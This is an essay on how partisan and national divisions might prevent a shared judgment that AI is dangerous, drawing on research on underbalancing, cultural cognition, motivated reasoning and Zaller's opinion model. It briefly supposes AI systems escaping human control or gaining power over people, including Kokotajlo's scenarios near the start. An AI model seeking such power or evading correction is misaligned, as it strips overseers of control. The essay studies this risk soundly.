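# Party and national politics as obstacles to agreement that AI is dangerous

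## Why politics might prevent a shared judgment that AI is dangerous

Among the most serious dangers that people associate with artificial intelligence (AI) is loss of human control, in which an AI system, or a group of them, gains so much power that nobody can correct it or switch it off. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), described this as a concern that once belonged to science fiction but had become more pressing. Even leaders of the companies building the most advanced systems were calling for a slowdown.

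People may be able to reverse an AI system's advantage over them only for a time, for example while it might still run on computers that its owners can disconnect. Parties and countries that agree on little else may have to recognise the danger and act together before that time runs out. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo calls the end of that time the point of no return and argues that it could come years before any AI visibly holds power. In two of Kokotajlo's scenarios, people lose their chance to act because of politics, well before any machine could overpower them. In one, AI is good at little except persuasion, but debate has become so tribal that nobody can get governments to take AI risk seriously. In the other, AI earns so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. Kokotajlo offers these scenarios as illustrations, without evidence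 that either is likely.

Political scientists have studied a similar failure between states. *Unanswered Threats* (Schweller, 2004) examines what Schweller calls underbalancing, in which a state fails to recognise a dangerous threat, chooses not to react, or reacts feebly. Fragmented states, whose leaders must attend first to politics at home, are the most prone to it. Schweller's later book, summarised in E-International Relations' *Review*, uses Britain and France between the world wars as main examples. British leaders would not risk domestic stability for security abroad, and class and ideological conflict left France with indecisive governments while German power grew. The reviewer was not persuaded by Schweller's answer to the objection that underbalancing is easy to diagnose in hindsight. Nobody has that hindsight about AI yet, so a party that dismisses the danger today may be failing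 to see it or may be right. One of Schweller's cases also suggests that states can recover from a slow start. Argentina and Brazil, both divided, underreacted to Paraguay in the 1860s and still won the war that followed, though such a recovery may not be possible if a danger becomes irreversible.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting politics to get in the way has four premises:

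1. Checking such a system takes a common judgment, across parties and countries, that it is dangerous.
2. Views of AI danger will come to follow party, ideology or nation.
3. Once they do, evidence will not bring the sides together in time.
4. Sides that do not share the judgment cannot act together.

If all four premises hold, nobody checks the system in time. But all four are less likely to hold together than any one of them is alone, because their probabilities multiply. For example, if each premise has a 70% chance of being true when the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

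Anyone who denies premise 1 believes that a few actors can stop a dangerous system alone, with either the company that built it or one government shutting it down. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, took a position close to this in September 2026. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reported that Sacks told companies that wanted a slower pace to slow themselves down, without using Washington to force their competitors to do the same. That could be enough if the danger lay in one company's systems, but it is a poor answer when competitors are close behind. Kokotajlo describes a case in which a dangerous system is still contained, but other developers are about to build their own and there is too little time to convince them of the risk.

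Premise 2 is a forecast. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, expects AI to activate existing divisions and become a partisan issue, as trade and immigration did. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* urges campaigners to keep out of other political fights, citing climate change as a warning. Research on how American partisans form their views gives the forecast some support. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that partisans have moved apart over whole domains of policy rather than one issue at a time. If so, a new issue could divide partisans in the same way as the policy domain it falls into.

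Early evidence from the American states suggests that AI did not at first divide the parties. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and followed AI bills through the legislatures of Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support for AI legislation in both parties from 2019 to 2022, partly because neither party yet had a line on it. They think the opportunity for bipartisan legislation has since narrowed, as lobbying became better organised and AI became attached to subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions. Their evidence probably overstates the early agreement, because only about 2% of the legislators they approached replied, and they followed only bills that passed, which excludes any that died of party conflict. Someone who denies premise 2 must expect either that opinion will stay scattered within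 each party and each country, or that any division will be shallow and brief.

Someone who rejects premise 3 thinks that evidence can still move people after the sides have formed. The most hopeful version of this view is that a grave enough threat unites a country by itself. Myrick (2021), in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, tested that idea on threats from foreign powers. In a survey experiment, 2,500 American adults read intelligence reports about China. Democrats' and Republicans' attitudes to China moved closer together when the information came from nonpartisan experts, but further apart when it came with a cue, a signal of where a party's leaders stood. Myrick also found that past security crises narrowed the gap between the parties' ratings of the president, but only briefly. A later experiment, *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, found that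 a threat from China did not change how partisans felt about each other, though it cast doubt on the view that such threats will drive Americans further apart.

So a threat does not reliably unite people, and who warns them of it seems to matter a good deal. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI, because an AI system built at home, unlike a foreign rival, is not a familiar kind of enemy. Premise 3 also depends heavily on the words "in time", since agreement that takes twenty years may come soon enough for some dangers but too late for others.

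Premise 4 is distinct from premise 1, since a person can reject either and keep the other. Someone who rejects premise 1 thinks that a few can act alone, while someone who rejects premise 4 accepts that many must act but thinks they can do so for different reasons. Jacobson and colleagues give some grounds for rejecting premise 4. A light rule, such as a duty to disclose the use of AI, may appeal to Republicans because it burdens business little, and to Democrats because it is a first step or the most that can pass. They also warn that such agreement can overstate the real consensus and break down when stronger measures come up. Restraining a powerful and profitable AI system would presumably be a strong measure, so premise 4 is more plausible for that action, which matters most, than for ordinary legislation.

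### Common judgment, politicization and polarization

A shared judgment exists when enough of the people and governments able to act accept that an AI system endangers them all, and know that the others accept it too. It does not require unanimity. A large majority in a poll does not establish it, since 80% of a population may be worried while the few officials who could intervene are not.

By definition, a shared judgment also requires knowing that others agree, which is easy to overlook. Suppose that two governments each control half of the computers running a dangerous system, and that shutting down one half only gives an advantage to whoever keeps the other. Both governments are privately convinced of the danger, but neither acts because neither knows that the other is convinced. Voters can be in a similar position. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) reports that Americans misjudge what people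 on the other political side believe. It suggests that one reason the most politically engaged do so is that they correctly see how far apart politicians are and assume that voters are just as divided.

A question becomes politicized when parties or other organised political groups start to contest it. Polarization means that groups' opinions move further apart, measured over time on the same question. The two are hard to tell apart when leaders fight over a question but voters agree on it. Human control of AI came close to this in the autumn of 2026. Basu described a Washington deeply divided over whether to unleash AI or contain it. But in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which Fortune published the following month, about 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI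 under human control. The question had become politicized, but there was little sign of polarization on that point.

Some researchers use "politicization" more broadly. Hart, Chinn and Soroka (2020), in *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, measured it by how often politicians appeared in news stories. By that measure, coverage of politicians uniting against a risk is highly politicized, even though it lacks the contest that the narrower sense requires. Opinion can also polarize before any party takes up a question, for instance because people on each side have different jobs or follow different news.

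People often mistakenly infer that the public is polarized from conflict in Congress. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, quote a retired senator, Warren Rudman, who did so in 1995. They distinguish polarization as a state, being far apart, from polarization as a process, moving apart, and both from incivility, since how rude people are need not reflect how much they disagree. They also describe four forms of polarization: opinions can spread out, they can gather into two camps with few people in between, opinions on one question can come to predict opinions on others, and opinions can line up with the groups people belong to.

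DiMaggio and colleagues imagine a population in which everyone takes an extreme position on every question but chooses it by tossing a coin, to show why the links between questions matter. People would quarrel and politics might deadlock, but no lasting camps could form, because two people who agreed on one question would be as likely as not to disagree on the next. Views of AI danger would be harder to reconcile if they were tied to views on taxes, immigration and the president.

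### The partisan gap, group identity and salience

The partisan gap is the percentage of Democrats who give an answer minus the percentage of Republicans who give it. It can grow while the national figure stays the same, as an invented example shows. The example assumes two parties of equal size and two polls, taken some years apart, that ask people whether AI danger worries them.

| | Democrats worried | Republicans worried | National average | Partisan gap |
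|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier poll | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Later poll | 75% | 45% | 60% | 30 points |

The average level of worry about AI did not change between the two polls, but most Republicans were worried in the earlier poll and most are not in the later one. A Republican candidate who warns about AI now disagrees with most of the party.

A partisan gap in worry about AI can open without anyone changing their mind. If each party has 100 members, 60 of them worried, and 15 worried Republicans switch parties with 15 unworried Democrats, there will be 75 worried Democrats and 45 worried Republicans. Kenworthy (2025) calls this kind of change sorting and distinguishes it from movement toward the extremes. In Kenworthy's account, ordinary Americans have sorted themselves more cleanly into the two parties while staying in the centre, but their elected representatives have both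 sorted and moved toward the extremes. A 30-point gap also leaves plenty of disagreement within each party. In this example, party accounts for only about 9% of the variation in people's answers.

A gap between two groups' beliefs is not enough to show what caused it. A belief is identity-coded when it has come to signal which group a person belongs to, so that friends, colleagues or fellow party members will treat changing it as a kind of desertion. But two groups can also differ because they have different things to gain and lose. Jacobson and colleagues describe such a case in Idaho, where courts had begun to use algorithms to assess which defendants they could safely release before trial. The cash bail industry supported regulating the algorithms, which threatened its income.

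The same could happen with AI danger if one party's voters held more shares in AI companies or more of the jobs in building data centres. A poll would then show a gap between the parties, which an observer might mistake for tribal loyalty. The observer could tell the difference by asking what would change people's minds. Compensation or a new job could close a gap caused by interests, but it would do little to change the mind of someone whose neighbours would see the new opinion as a betrayal. Real cases are often mixed, because people who share an interest tend to form groups and then become loyal to them.

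Salience is how much weight people give an issue compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. Two voters may both believe that AI could escape human control, but if one chooses a candidate on that issue and the other on food prices, only the first gives politicians a reason to act on it. An identity-coded belief can also have low salience, as when someone repeats a party's line on an issue they rarely think about. Polls often measure something slightly different from salience. In the Associated Press poll, 8 in 10 adults rated human control as a highly important aim for AI policy, but they were not asked to weigh AI against inflation or health care.

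### Where the divisions can run, and what they can be about

Opinion on AI danger could divide along party, ideological or national lines, which need not coincide. Parties compete for office, whereas an ideology is an outlook, for example on how far governments should restrain business, and it can cut across parties or split one. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 the share with that worry rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Individual politicians do not always follow their party or ideology. Basu reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, was investigating AI's "existential risk" while the Republican president dismissed the safety warnings, and that Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, had come out in favour of slowing development.

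Nations can be divided over AI even when their domestic parties agree. If both parties in a country believe that it must build powerful AI before a rival does, that shared belief is an obstacle to a common judgment with the rival. Party conflict can also make agreement between countries harder. The dissertation *Partisan polarization and international politics* finds that growing polarization makes the United States a less credible adversary and a less reliable ally. Another government would have reason to doubt an American promise to restrain AI if it expected the next president to drop it.

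People can also disagree about whether the danger is real, how much it matters beside other concerns, and what to do about it. Schweller draws a similar distinction in defining consensus among a country's leaders, who may disagree about whether something is a problem, what kind of problem it is, and how to remedy it. President Trump, in the remarks that Basu quotes, disputed whether the danger was real, saying that critics were raising "things that won't happen". Congressional Democrats mostly agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about the remedy, with proposals ranging from a special Senate committee to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Among the public, the Associated Press poll found Republicans more likely than Democrats to give high importance to competing with countries such as China, which is largely a difference in priorities.

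Some of these disagreements threaten a common judgment more than others. People who argue about remedies have usually accepted that the danger exists, so they can bargain. When the dispute is over whether it exists, the two sides have nothing to bargain about, unless the doubters want something else in return. Disagreements about how much weight to give the danger are the hardest to see from outside. Two governments may both accept that an AI system could escape control, yet each may keep running its own because it fears the other government more.

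## How a danger becomes a sign of group loyalty

A division over AI danger would be hardest to heal if the opposing beliefs had become signs of group loyalty. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has studied how beliefs about risk can become such signs. *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus* (Kahan, Jamieson et al., 2017) explained the process step by step and tested part of that explanation on a disease that Americans had not yet begun to argue about.

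### From feelings to group conflict

Psychologists who study the affect heuristic think people mostly judge the costs and benefits of something like nuclear power by how they already feel about it, rather than weighing them first and then forming a feeling. A person starts with a good or bad feeling about nuclear power, and that feeling shapes their beliefs about how dangerous reactors are, how useful they are, whether regulators are honest and which experts to listen to. This would explain why someone's beliefs about a danger tend to be consistent with one another, but not why the feeling is good in one person and bad in another.

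Kahan's explanation is cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's own group. People find it uncomfortable to believe that something they admire is dangerous, or that something they despise is harmless. So a person who admires business will be slow to accept that industry is damaging the climate, while a person who blames business for inequality will accept it readily. Friends and neighbours add to the pressure, because people who share a moral outlook usually share beliefs about what is harmful and may think less of a member who disagrees.

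On their own, these two ideas predict far more conflict than there is. Kahan and colleagues point out that Americans have no serious public dispute about medical X-rays, the magnetic fields of power lines or nanotechnology in consumer products. Genetically modified (GM) food bitterly divides people in France and several other European countries, but most Americans do not realise that about three quarters of the food products in their supermarkets contain it. The reverse happened with nuclear power. Public fear crippled the American industry in the 1980s, while the French took pride in theirs. The physical properties of a technology therefore cannot fully explain whether it divides people.

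Kahan thinks that group loyalty normally helps people agree. They can check only a little of the science they depend on, so they learn whom to believe, mostly from others like themselves. Churchgoers and atheists, for example, each see what others in their own group do about vaccines. A group that kept misleading its members about matters of life and death would not last long, so most groups end up trusting sound science and agreeing with one another, even though their members learn from different people.

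In Kahan's account, a risk becomes divisive when an antagonistic meme spreads, meaning a widely repeated argument that ties a position on the risk to contempt for another group. Beliefs about the risk then come to signal which group a person belongs to. People still trust their own group, but the groups now support opposite answers. Because these arguments can arise more or less by accident, a danger could stay uncontroversial for years and then divide people quickly.

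### Why loyalty can be rational

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) argue in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* that adopting a false belief to stay on good terms with friends can be a sensible choice. They imagine a worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who admits to being anxious about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who tells colleagues that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Both could well lose friends over it, and neither can change the climate by what they believe, buy or vote for.

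Suppose one voter's opinion has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a country's policy on some danger, and the right policy is worth $10 million to that voter. Holding the correct opinion is worth 10 cents to them, much less than a friendship they might lose by holding it. But if 100 million voters all adopt their friends' opinion for this reason, the country may choose the wrong policy, and each of them loses $10 million. Kahan and colleagues call this a "tragedy of the risk-perception commons", by analogy with herders who each gain by adding one more animal to a shared pasture until the grass is gone.

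Nobody has to do this sum consciously, since according to Kahan people seek out and believe what suits their group without noticing. But the sum depends on voters counting only what the policy is worth to themselves and those close to them. A voter who cared equally about all 100 million people would value a correct opinion at $10 million instead of 10 cents, and might think that worth a quarrel.

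The argument also applies less well to the few people who can act on a danger directly. A senator or the head of an AI company can change what happens, so being wrong has worse consequences for them. But a senator who breaks with the party's view can lose an election as well as friends. Whether officials reason better than voters about a danger tied to group identity therefore depends partly on how firmly their voters hold the party's view.

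### Two vaccines against cancer

Kahan's favourite illustration compares the vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV), both sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. American states made the hepatitis B vaccine compulsory for schoolchildren with little fuss, but a few years later the HPV vaccine caused a national political row.

Kahan and colleagues attribute the difference to how people first heard of the two vaccines. State legislatures had left decisions about school vaccinations to public health agencies, which approved the hepatitis B vaccine, and most parents learned of it from their child's doctor. Republicans and Democrats, evangelicals and atheists could all see parents like themselves accepting it. It was then a vaccine for adolescents, as the HPV vaccine would be, and hepatitis B vaccination rates were still well over 90% during the years when legislators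 were fighting over HPV.

The company that made the HPV vaccine wanted to dominate the market before a competitor won approval, so it sought fast-track approval for a version for women and girls only and campaigned for state legislatures to make vaccination compulsory. This turned a routine decision by health officials into a contest between politicians. Parents now learned about the vaccine from political news and heard nicknames for it such as "slut shot" and "virgin vaccine". Liberal commentators accused conservatives of valuing girls' virginity above their lives, and a conservative commentator accused the vaccine's backers of using teenage girls as lab rats for a monopoly. The proposed mandates failed in dozens of states in 2007 and 2008.

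The comparison makes Kahan's account plausible, but two cases are too few to show what caused the difference. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood, so a doctor can recommend the vaccine without bringing up sex. People might have objected to the HPV vaccine on moral grounds even with a quieter launch, though perhaps less strongly.

### The Zika experiment

An experiment can give better evidence of the cause, because researchers can change the message while keeping the disease the same. In the spring of 2016 Kahan and colleagues chose Zika, a virus spread mainly by mosquitoes that can cause birth defects when it infects pregnant women. Surveys over the previous five months had found that what Americans knew and believed about Zika did not differ meaningfully by ideology or religion. But opponents of immigration had started calling it the latest undocumented immigrant, and climate activists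 had started presenting it as a sign of what a warmer world would bring.

The researchers recruited 2,400 American adults through the polling company YouGov and gave each one of three news stories about the Zika virus. All three contained the same accurate health information, based on an advisory from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One story covered only public health. Another opened with a warning from a group called Save our Planet that global warming could spread Zika, and listed the virus alongside floods, droughts and hurricanes. The third opened with a warning from a group called Protect America's Borders that immigrants could spread Zika, and listed the virus alongside crime, unemployment and the cost of welfare.

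The researchers measured people's values with twelve statements that form two scales. People score higher on the hierarchy scale if they agree that society has become "too soft and feminine" and disagree that inequalities of wealth, race and sex need to be drastically reduced. They score higher on the individualism scale if they agree that the government interferes too much in everyday life. People who score high on both scales, called hierarchical individualists, tend to worry about immigration and doubt the dangers of climate change. Egalitarian communitarians, who score low on both, tend to do the reverse.

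Participants then rated how much risk Zika posed to health in the United States and how worried they were that it would reach their area. The researchers combined the two answers into one concern score. In the table, zero is roughly the average for all participants, scores are in standard deviations, and each figure has a margin of error of about ±0.12.

| Story | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians |
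|---|---|---|
| Public health only | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| Global warming | −0.49 | 0.25 |
| Unlawful immigration | 0.16 | −0.05 |

The egalitarian communitarians were more worried than the hierarchical individualists by 0.45 after the health story and by about 0.75 after the global warming story. After the immigration story, the hierarchical individualists were more worried. These figures come from the corrected version of the paper, as the journal issued an erratum for errors in the original. The corrected version still mistakenly calls both groups "the latter" in the sentence describing the immigration result, but the regression results make clear which group moved in which direction.

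The global warming story made hierarchical individualists, who disliked the association, less worried about Zika than the plain health story did, but it left egalitarian communitarians exactly as worried. A climate group that used this message would have lost one audience without making the other more concerned. The immigration story raised concern among the people it suited but lowered it by a similar amount among the others.

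Both loaded stories also slightly lowered readers' scores on a test of facts about the virus, by 0.12 standard deviations compared with the health story. Some readers were more willing to accept false statements when fear of Zika suited their side. Among people one standard deviation above average in science comprehension, the chance of wrongly agreeing that Europe had a Zika outbreak was 27 percentage points higher when fear fitted their group's outlook than when it did not. For people of average comprehension, the difference was about 4 points. Those with higher comprehension also became more likely to believe that infection always causes noticeable symptoms. This belief sounds alarming but is falsely reassuring, because people without symptoms can pass the virus on through sex.

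That last mistake doesn't fit well with the idea that loyalty is rational. Being wrong about Zika, unlike being wrong about the climate, could harm a person's own child. People weighing friendship against accuracy should have taken more care here, so the habit of siding with their group seems to carry over to cases where it doesn't benefit them.

The experiment had no detectable effect on support for policies against Zika, such as developing a vaccine. Kahan and colleagues think this is only weak evidence against their account, because most participants already supported such measures and each read only one story. That is reasonable, but for a danger that requires joint action, support for policy matters more than worry. The experiment shows that one article can shift how people feel about a new danger, but it did not test whether repeated exposure would change what they want done about it.

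The study has other limits. The two groups already differed over Zika after the plain health story, so the topic was not perfectly neutral to begin with. The reversed gap, at about 0.2, was less than half the size of the original. When the researchers sorted people by party and ideology instead of by cultural values, the immigration effect remained but the global warming effect disappeared. They take this as evidence that values measure group loyalty better, but a sceptic could answer that the result depends on which scale they choose.

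Both loaded stories also named a campaign group as the source of the warning. Readers may have discounted the warning because they distrusted the group, as voters do with cues from the opposing party. Kahan and colleagues reply that people who rely on such shortcuts should mostly be those who reason least carefully, but the distortion in their experiment was greatest among those who understood science best. This reply depends on whether people who reason well are more biased, and later studies have given good reasons to doubt that they are.

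### Whether better reasoning makes the divide worse

The idea goes back to the 2012 climate study, in which Kahan and colleagues asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and tested them on basic science and mathematical word problems. If people doubted climate change because they found the evidence hard to follow, people with higher scores should have been more worried, and the gap between cultural groups should have been narrower among them.

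Neither prediction came true. Over the whole sample, people with better scores were very slightly less worried about climate change. In a summary for a reporter, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* reports that less concerned people averaged 12.6 correct answers out of 22, and more concerned people 12.3. The cultural groups differed widely, with an average rating of 3.15 among hierarchical individualists and 7.4 among egalitarian communitarians, and the gap was wider among people who scored well. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). Ratings of nuclear power showed a similar pattern.

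These correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.12 means that test scores account for between 1% and 2% of the variation in concern among hierarchical individualists. So the study gives strong evidence that scientific knowledge did not close the gap, but much weaker evidence that it widened it. Because the study was a survey, it also cannot show why better-informed people were further apart. Kahan suggested that they used their skills to find support for their own side and to explain away other evidence. Another possibility is that people who know more science also follow politics more, and so know better what their side believes.

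To test Kahan's suggestion, researchers used a puzzle on which people often go wrong. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example with invented figures:

| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in about 75% of the cities with gun control (223 out of 298) and in about 84% of the others (107 out of 128), so cities with gun control did better. Many people compare 223 with 107 instead of comparing the proportions, and conclude that gun control increases crime. In the original experiment, Kahan and others found that people who were good with numbers solved such puzzles more often than other people, but only when the answer was neutral or suited their politics. This effect is called motivated numeracy.

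Other researchers have mostly failed to replicate this result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count six failures, three mixed results and one independent success, with Australians. Kahan had blamed earlier failures on small and unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, about twice as many people as in the original study. One of the original researchers had confirmed beforehand that the panel was suitable. The new study covered gun control and four other divisive subjects.

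In this study, people who were better with numbers did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, the result even leaned in the opposite direction, with bias appearing among the less numerate but not the more numerate. But consistent with one part of Kahan's account, participants were 9 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, and most of that difference remained after the researchers accounted for participants' prior beliefs.

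Evidence about climate change is less clear. In an experiment with two fictitious studies, *Motivated reasoning about climate change* found that people tended to judge the studies in line with their existing attitudes, and that more numerate people judged them more evenly. The results were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how much people's attitudes influenced their judgments.

Together, these studies support the view that group loyalty affects how people read evidence, but give little support to the idea that the best reasoners are affected most. This makes premise 3 somewhat less likely. If people used their skill with evidence only to defend their own side, better explanations of AI danger could deepen a division. Stagnaro and colleagues' results suggest that better explanations are more likely to help, if only a little. The results also weaken Kahan's reply to the objection that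 his Zika readers were reacting to the messenger.

### Loyalty or differing trust

The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath developed that objection into a broader argument in 2019. They accept that partisans often respond differently to the same evidence on climate change, but point out that this can happen even when people are trying to be accurate, if they trust different sources. Someone who believes that climate scientists exaggerate to win grants has a reason to give their reports little weight. The reason may be bad, but the person can still be trying to find the truth.

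Druckman still defends motivated reasoning as an explanation, and Bayes, Druckman and Molden (2026) conclude from a review of the research, *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization*, that it creates and sustains the partisan divide over climate change. But much of the evidence they review could fit either explanation. In one experiment, people rated an argument about drilling for oil as stronger when told it came from their own party. In another study, 72% of strong Republicans knew that scientists believed humans were causing climate change, but only 36% believed it themselves. Those who knew the scientists' view but disagreed could have been protecting their standing among other Republicans or could have sincerely distrusted the scientists.

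A case from Florida suggests that parties can respond differently to a danger because of differing trust rather than a wish to fit in. Bayes and colleagues report that when officials advised people to evacuate before a hurricane in 2017, residents of Republican-leaning precincts were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to do so than residents of Democratic-leaning ones. Earlier hurricanes had produced no such gap. Fitting in with the neighbours seems a weak reason to risk one's life, so it is more likely that many of those who stayed did not believe the warning, although loyalty may have helped to create that distrust.

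The result of Stagnaro and colleagues' puzzle favours loyalty over differing trust as an explanation. People had to say what a table of numbers indicated, which they could do correctly without trusting whoever collected the numbers. Politics still made a difference of 9 points, which is more than differing trust alone should produce.

Researchers could better distinguish the two explanations by paying people for correct answers and keeping the answers private. People who were protecting their reputation should then give answers closer to the evidence, while people who sincerely distrusted its source should keep giving the answers they already believed. A narrower partisan gap would not prove unconscious loyalty, since some people may knowingly give a partisan answer when no money is at stake.

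Another test can detect whether party loyalty affects how much people trust a source. A researcher asks someone to estimate a disputed figure, such as the change in crime after a gun law, choosing a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then tells them that the true figure is higher than their estimate, but they don't know whether this source always tells the truth or always lies. Since they think the message is as likely to be false as true, it should not change how much they trust the source. If people trust the source more when its message supports their party's position, loyalty is affecting their trust.

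Whether distrust or loyalty is the main problem matters for anyone trying to warn the public. A messenger whom a group already trusts could change its members' minds fairly quickly if the main problem is distrust, but may lose the group's trust if it is loyalty.

### Messages that tie AI danger to an identity

Some public figures have already described fear of AI in ways that could tie it to one political side. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" with sustainability, social responsibility and de-growth as names for a long campaign against technology. A reader who dislikes environmentalists could conclude that worry about AI is another of their causes. Senator Josh Hawley, by contrast, made resistance to AI a matter of patriotism in a September 2025 speech to national conservatives, saying that Americanism could not coexist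 with a "transhumanist revolution".

According to *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Republican leaders have presented the moderation of online speech as ideologically biased and a threat to free speech. Companies also use the word "safety" for the rules that stop a chatbot from producing offensive text. A conservative who has come to see "safety" as a cover for censorship may be equally suspicious of a warning that an AI system could escape human control, though moderating speech and controlling AI systems have little in common.

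No published experiment appears to test whether any of these messages changes what people believe about AI danger. Researchers could model one on the Zika study. They would give everyone the same facts about loss of control, introduced to some readers as an environmentalist's warning, to others as a nationalist's, and to the rest with no such framing. To learn whether the message or its source caused any change in belief, they would also need versions in which one neutral source made all the arguments.

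Opinion may still be unsettled enough for such messages to make a difference. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that left-right ideology was a poor predictor of how people wanted governments to regulate AI. Their view of the risk mattered more, and people who saw AI mainly as a danger much more strongly preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. People with an internationalist outlook preferred international regulation to national regulation, while people with a nationalist outlook had almost no preference. Worry about AI may divide left and right more than views on regulation do, since YouGov found that fear of AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but not among conservatives.

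Andreessen and Hawley also compete for some of the same people. On Kahan's account, division is deepest when each side attaches a single, opposite meaning to a belief, as happened with the HPV vaccine. Conservatives, however, are hearing from Andreessen that fear of AI belongs to the environmental left and from Hawley that it belongs to patriots. While both messages circulate, they may divide conservatives from one another more than they divide Republicans from Democrats.

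## How party leaders and early voices set each side's view

Andreessen's and Hawley's messages about AI can change opinions only if people hear them and then believe them. The political scientist John Zaller built a theory of public opinion on those two steps. It helps explain why voters of both parties sometimes agree about a new issue and sometimes divide over it, and why the people who know most about politics are often the furthest apart.

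### Receiving a message and accepting it

In Zaller's model, the chance that a message changes someone's opinion is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they then accept it. Receiving a message means coming across it and understanding it, so people who follow politics closely receive many more messages than people who ignore politics.

Attentive people are also better at rejecting messages that conflict with their outlook. Magazinnik's *Microfoundations of Public Opinion* describes Zaller's assumption that people resist such messages only if they know enough to notice the conflict. An attentive Republican who hears a Democratic senator warn about AI knows the senator's party, but one who is only half listening may accept the warning without noticing who gave it.

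In an invented example, nobody is worried about AI at first, and attentive voters have a 90% chance of receiving a warning about it, compared with 20% for inattentive voters. The table gives the share of each group who become worried if leaders of both parties give the warning, and if Democratic leaders give it but Republican leaders dismiss it.

| Voters | Receive the warning | Accept it from both parties' leaders | Become worried | Accept it from Democratic leaders only | Become worried |
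|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive Democrats | 90% | 70% | 63% | 80% | 72% |
| Attentive Republicans | 90% | 70% | 63% | 10% | 9% |
| Inattentive Democrats | 20% | 70% | 14% | 70% | 14% |
| Inattentive Republicans | 20% | 70% | 14% | 60% | 12% |

When party leaders agree, attentive voters of both parties become equally worried, and much more worried than everyone else. When the leaders are divided, the partisan gap is 63 points among attentive voters but only 2 among inattentive ones. Attentive Republicans are equally well informed in both cases and differ only in what they know about who is giving the warning.

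Inattentive voters can also divide by party. Zaller (1992), in *Tests of the one-message model*, argues that the pattern of opinion change also depends on how intense the messages are and how familiar the issue is. If AI danger filled the news for a year, inattentive voters might have an 80% chance of receiving the warning. If they also learned which party it came from, and so accepted it at the same rates as attentive voters, 64% of inattentive Democrats would become worried, but only 8% of inattentive Republicans. Until then, a poll of all adults could show little division even if party activists and others who follow politics closely were already far apart.

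The third step in the model is how people answer polls. Zaller thinks most people have no settled opinion ready, so they average whatever comes to mind, and recent messages come to mind most easily. Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries them may be repeating last week's news, and could give a different answer a month later without having really changed their mind.

### How well the model fits real cases

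Zaller's main example is the Vietnam War. In 1964 nearly all American leaders supported it, and the Senate authorised the use of force by 88 votes to 2. Caughey (2013), in *Public Opinion*, charts support for the war among "hawks" and "doves", people inclined for or against the use of force. At first, the more politically aware people in both camps were more likely to support the war. By 1970, after the leaders had divided, the most aware hawks and doves differed widely in their support.

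How opinion changed in between is better evidence for the model than the division itself, since well-informed people might have reached opposite conclusions by thinking for themselves. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) points out that between 1964 and 1966, highly informed liberals turned against the war while moderately informed liberals became more supportive of it. The model can explain this. The antiwar message was still faint, so only the most attentive liberals received it, while the others mainly heard the louder message in favour of the war. Independent reasoning does not explain as easily why two groups of liberals moved in opposite directions at the same time.

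Leaders can also change opinion very quickly. In August 1971 President Nixon announced on television that he would impose controls on wages and prices, a major departure from his own policy. Researchers at Columbia University happened to be surveying political activists at the time. Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, reports that support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% virtually overnight, while Democratic activists, who already tended to favour controls, hardly changed. Support among the whole public rose by about 10 points over the following weeks. But commentators across the political spectrum had praised the decision, so the case shows how a president can move opinion when few prominent people object.

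The parties can switch positions. In 2007, under George W. Bush, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the federal budget deficit very important. By 2011, under Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to say so. Both the gap and its reversal were largest among well-informed people. A similar reversal could happen over AI, with the party out of power more alarmed about whatever the government allows companies to build.

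The model did much worse in a Canadian test. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, used interviews with 3,609 voters to study the 1988 election, which the parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. As Zaller would expect, politically aware voters were more likely to know where the parties stood on ties with the United States (65% of the most aware third, compared with 30% of the least aware). But among voters who did know, the more aware were no more likely to take the side that suited their party and values. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that when a campaign centres on one issue, anyone who receives the parties' messages can work out which message suits them.

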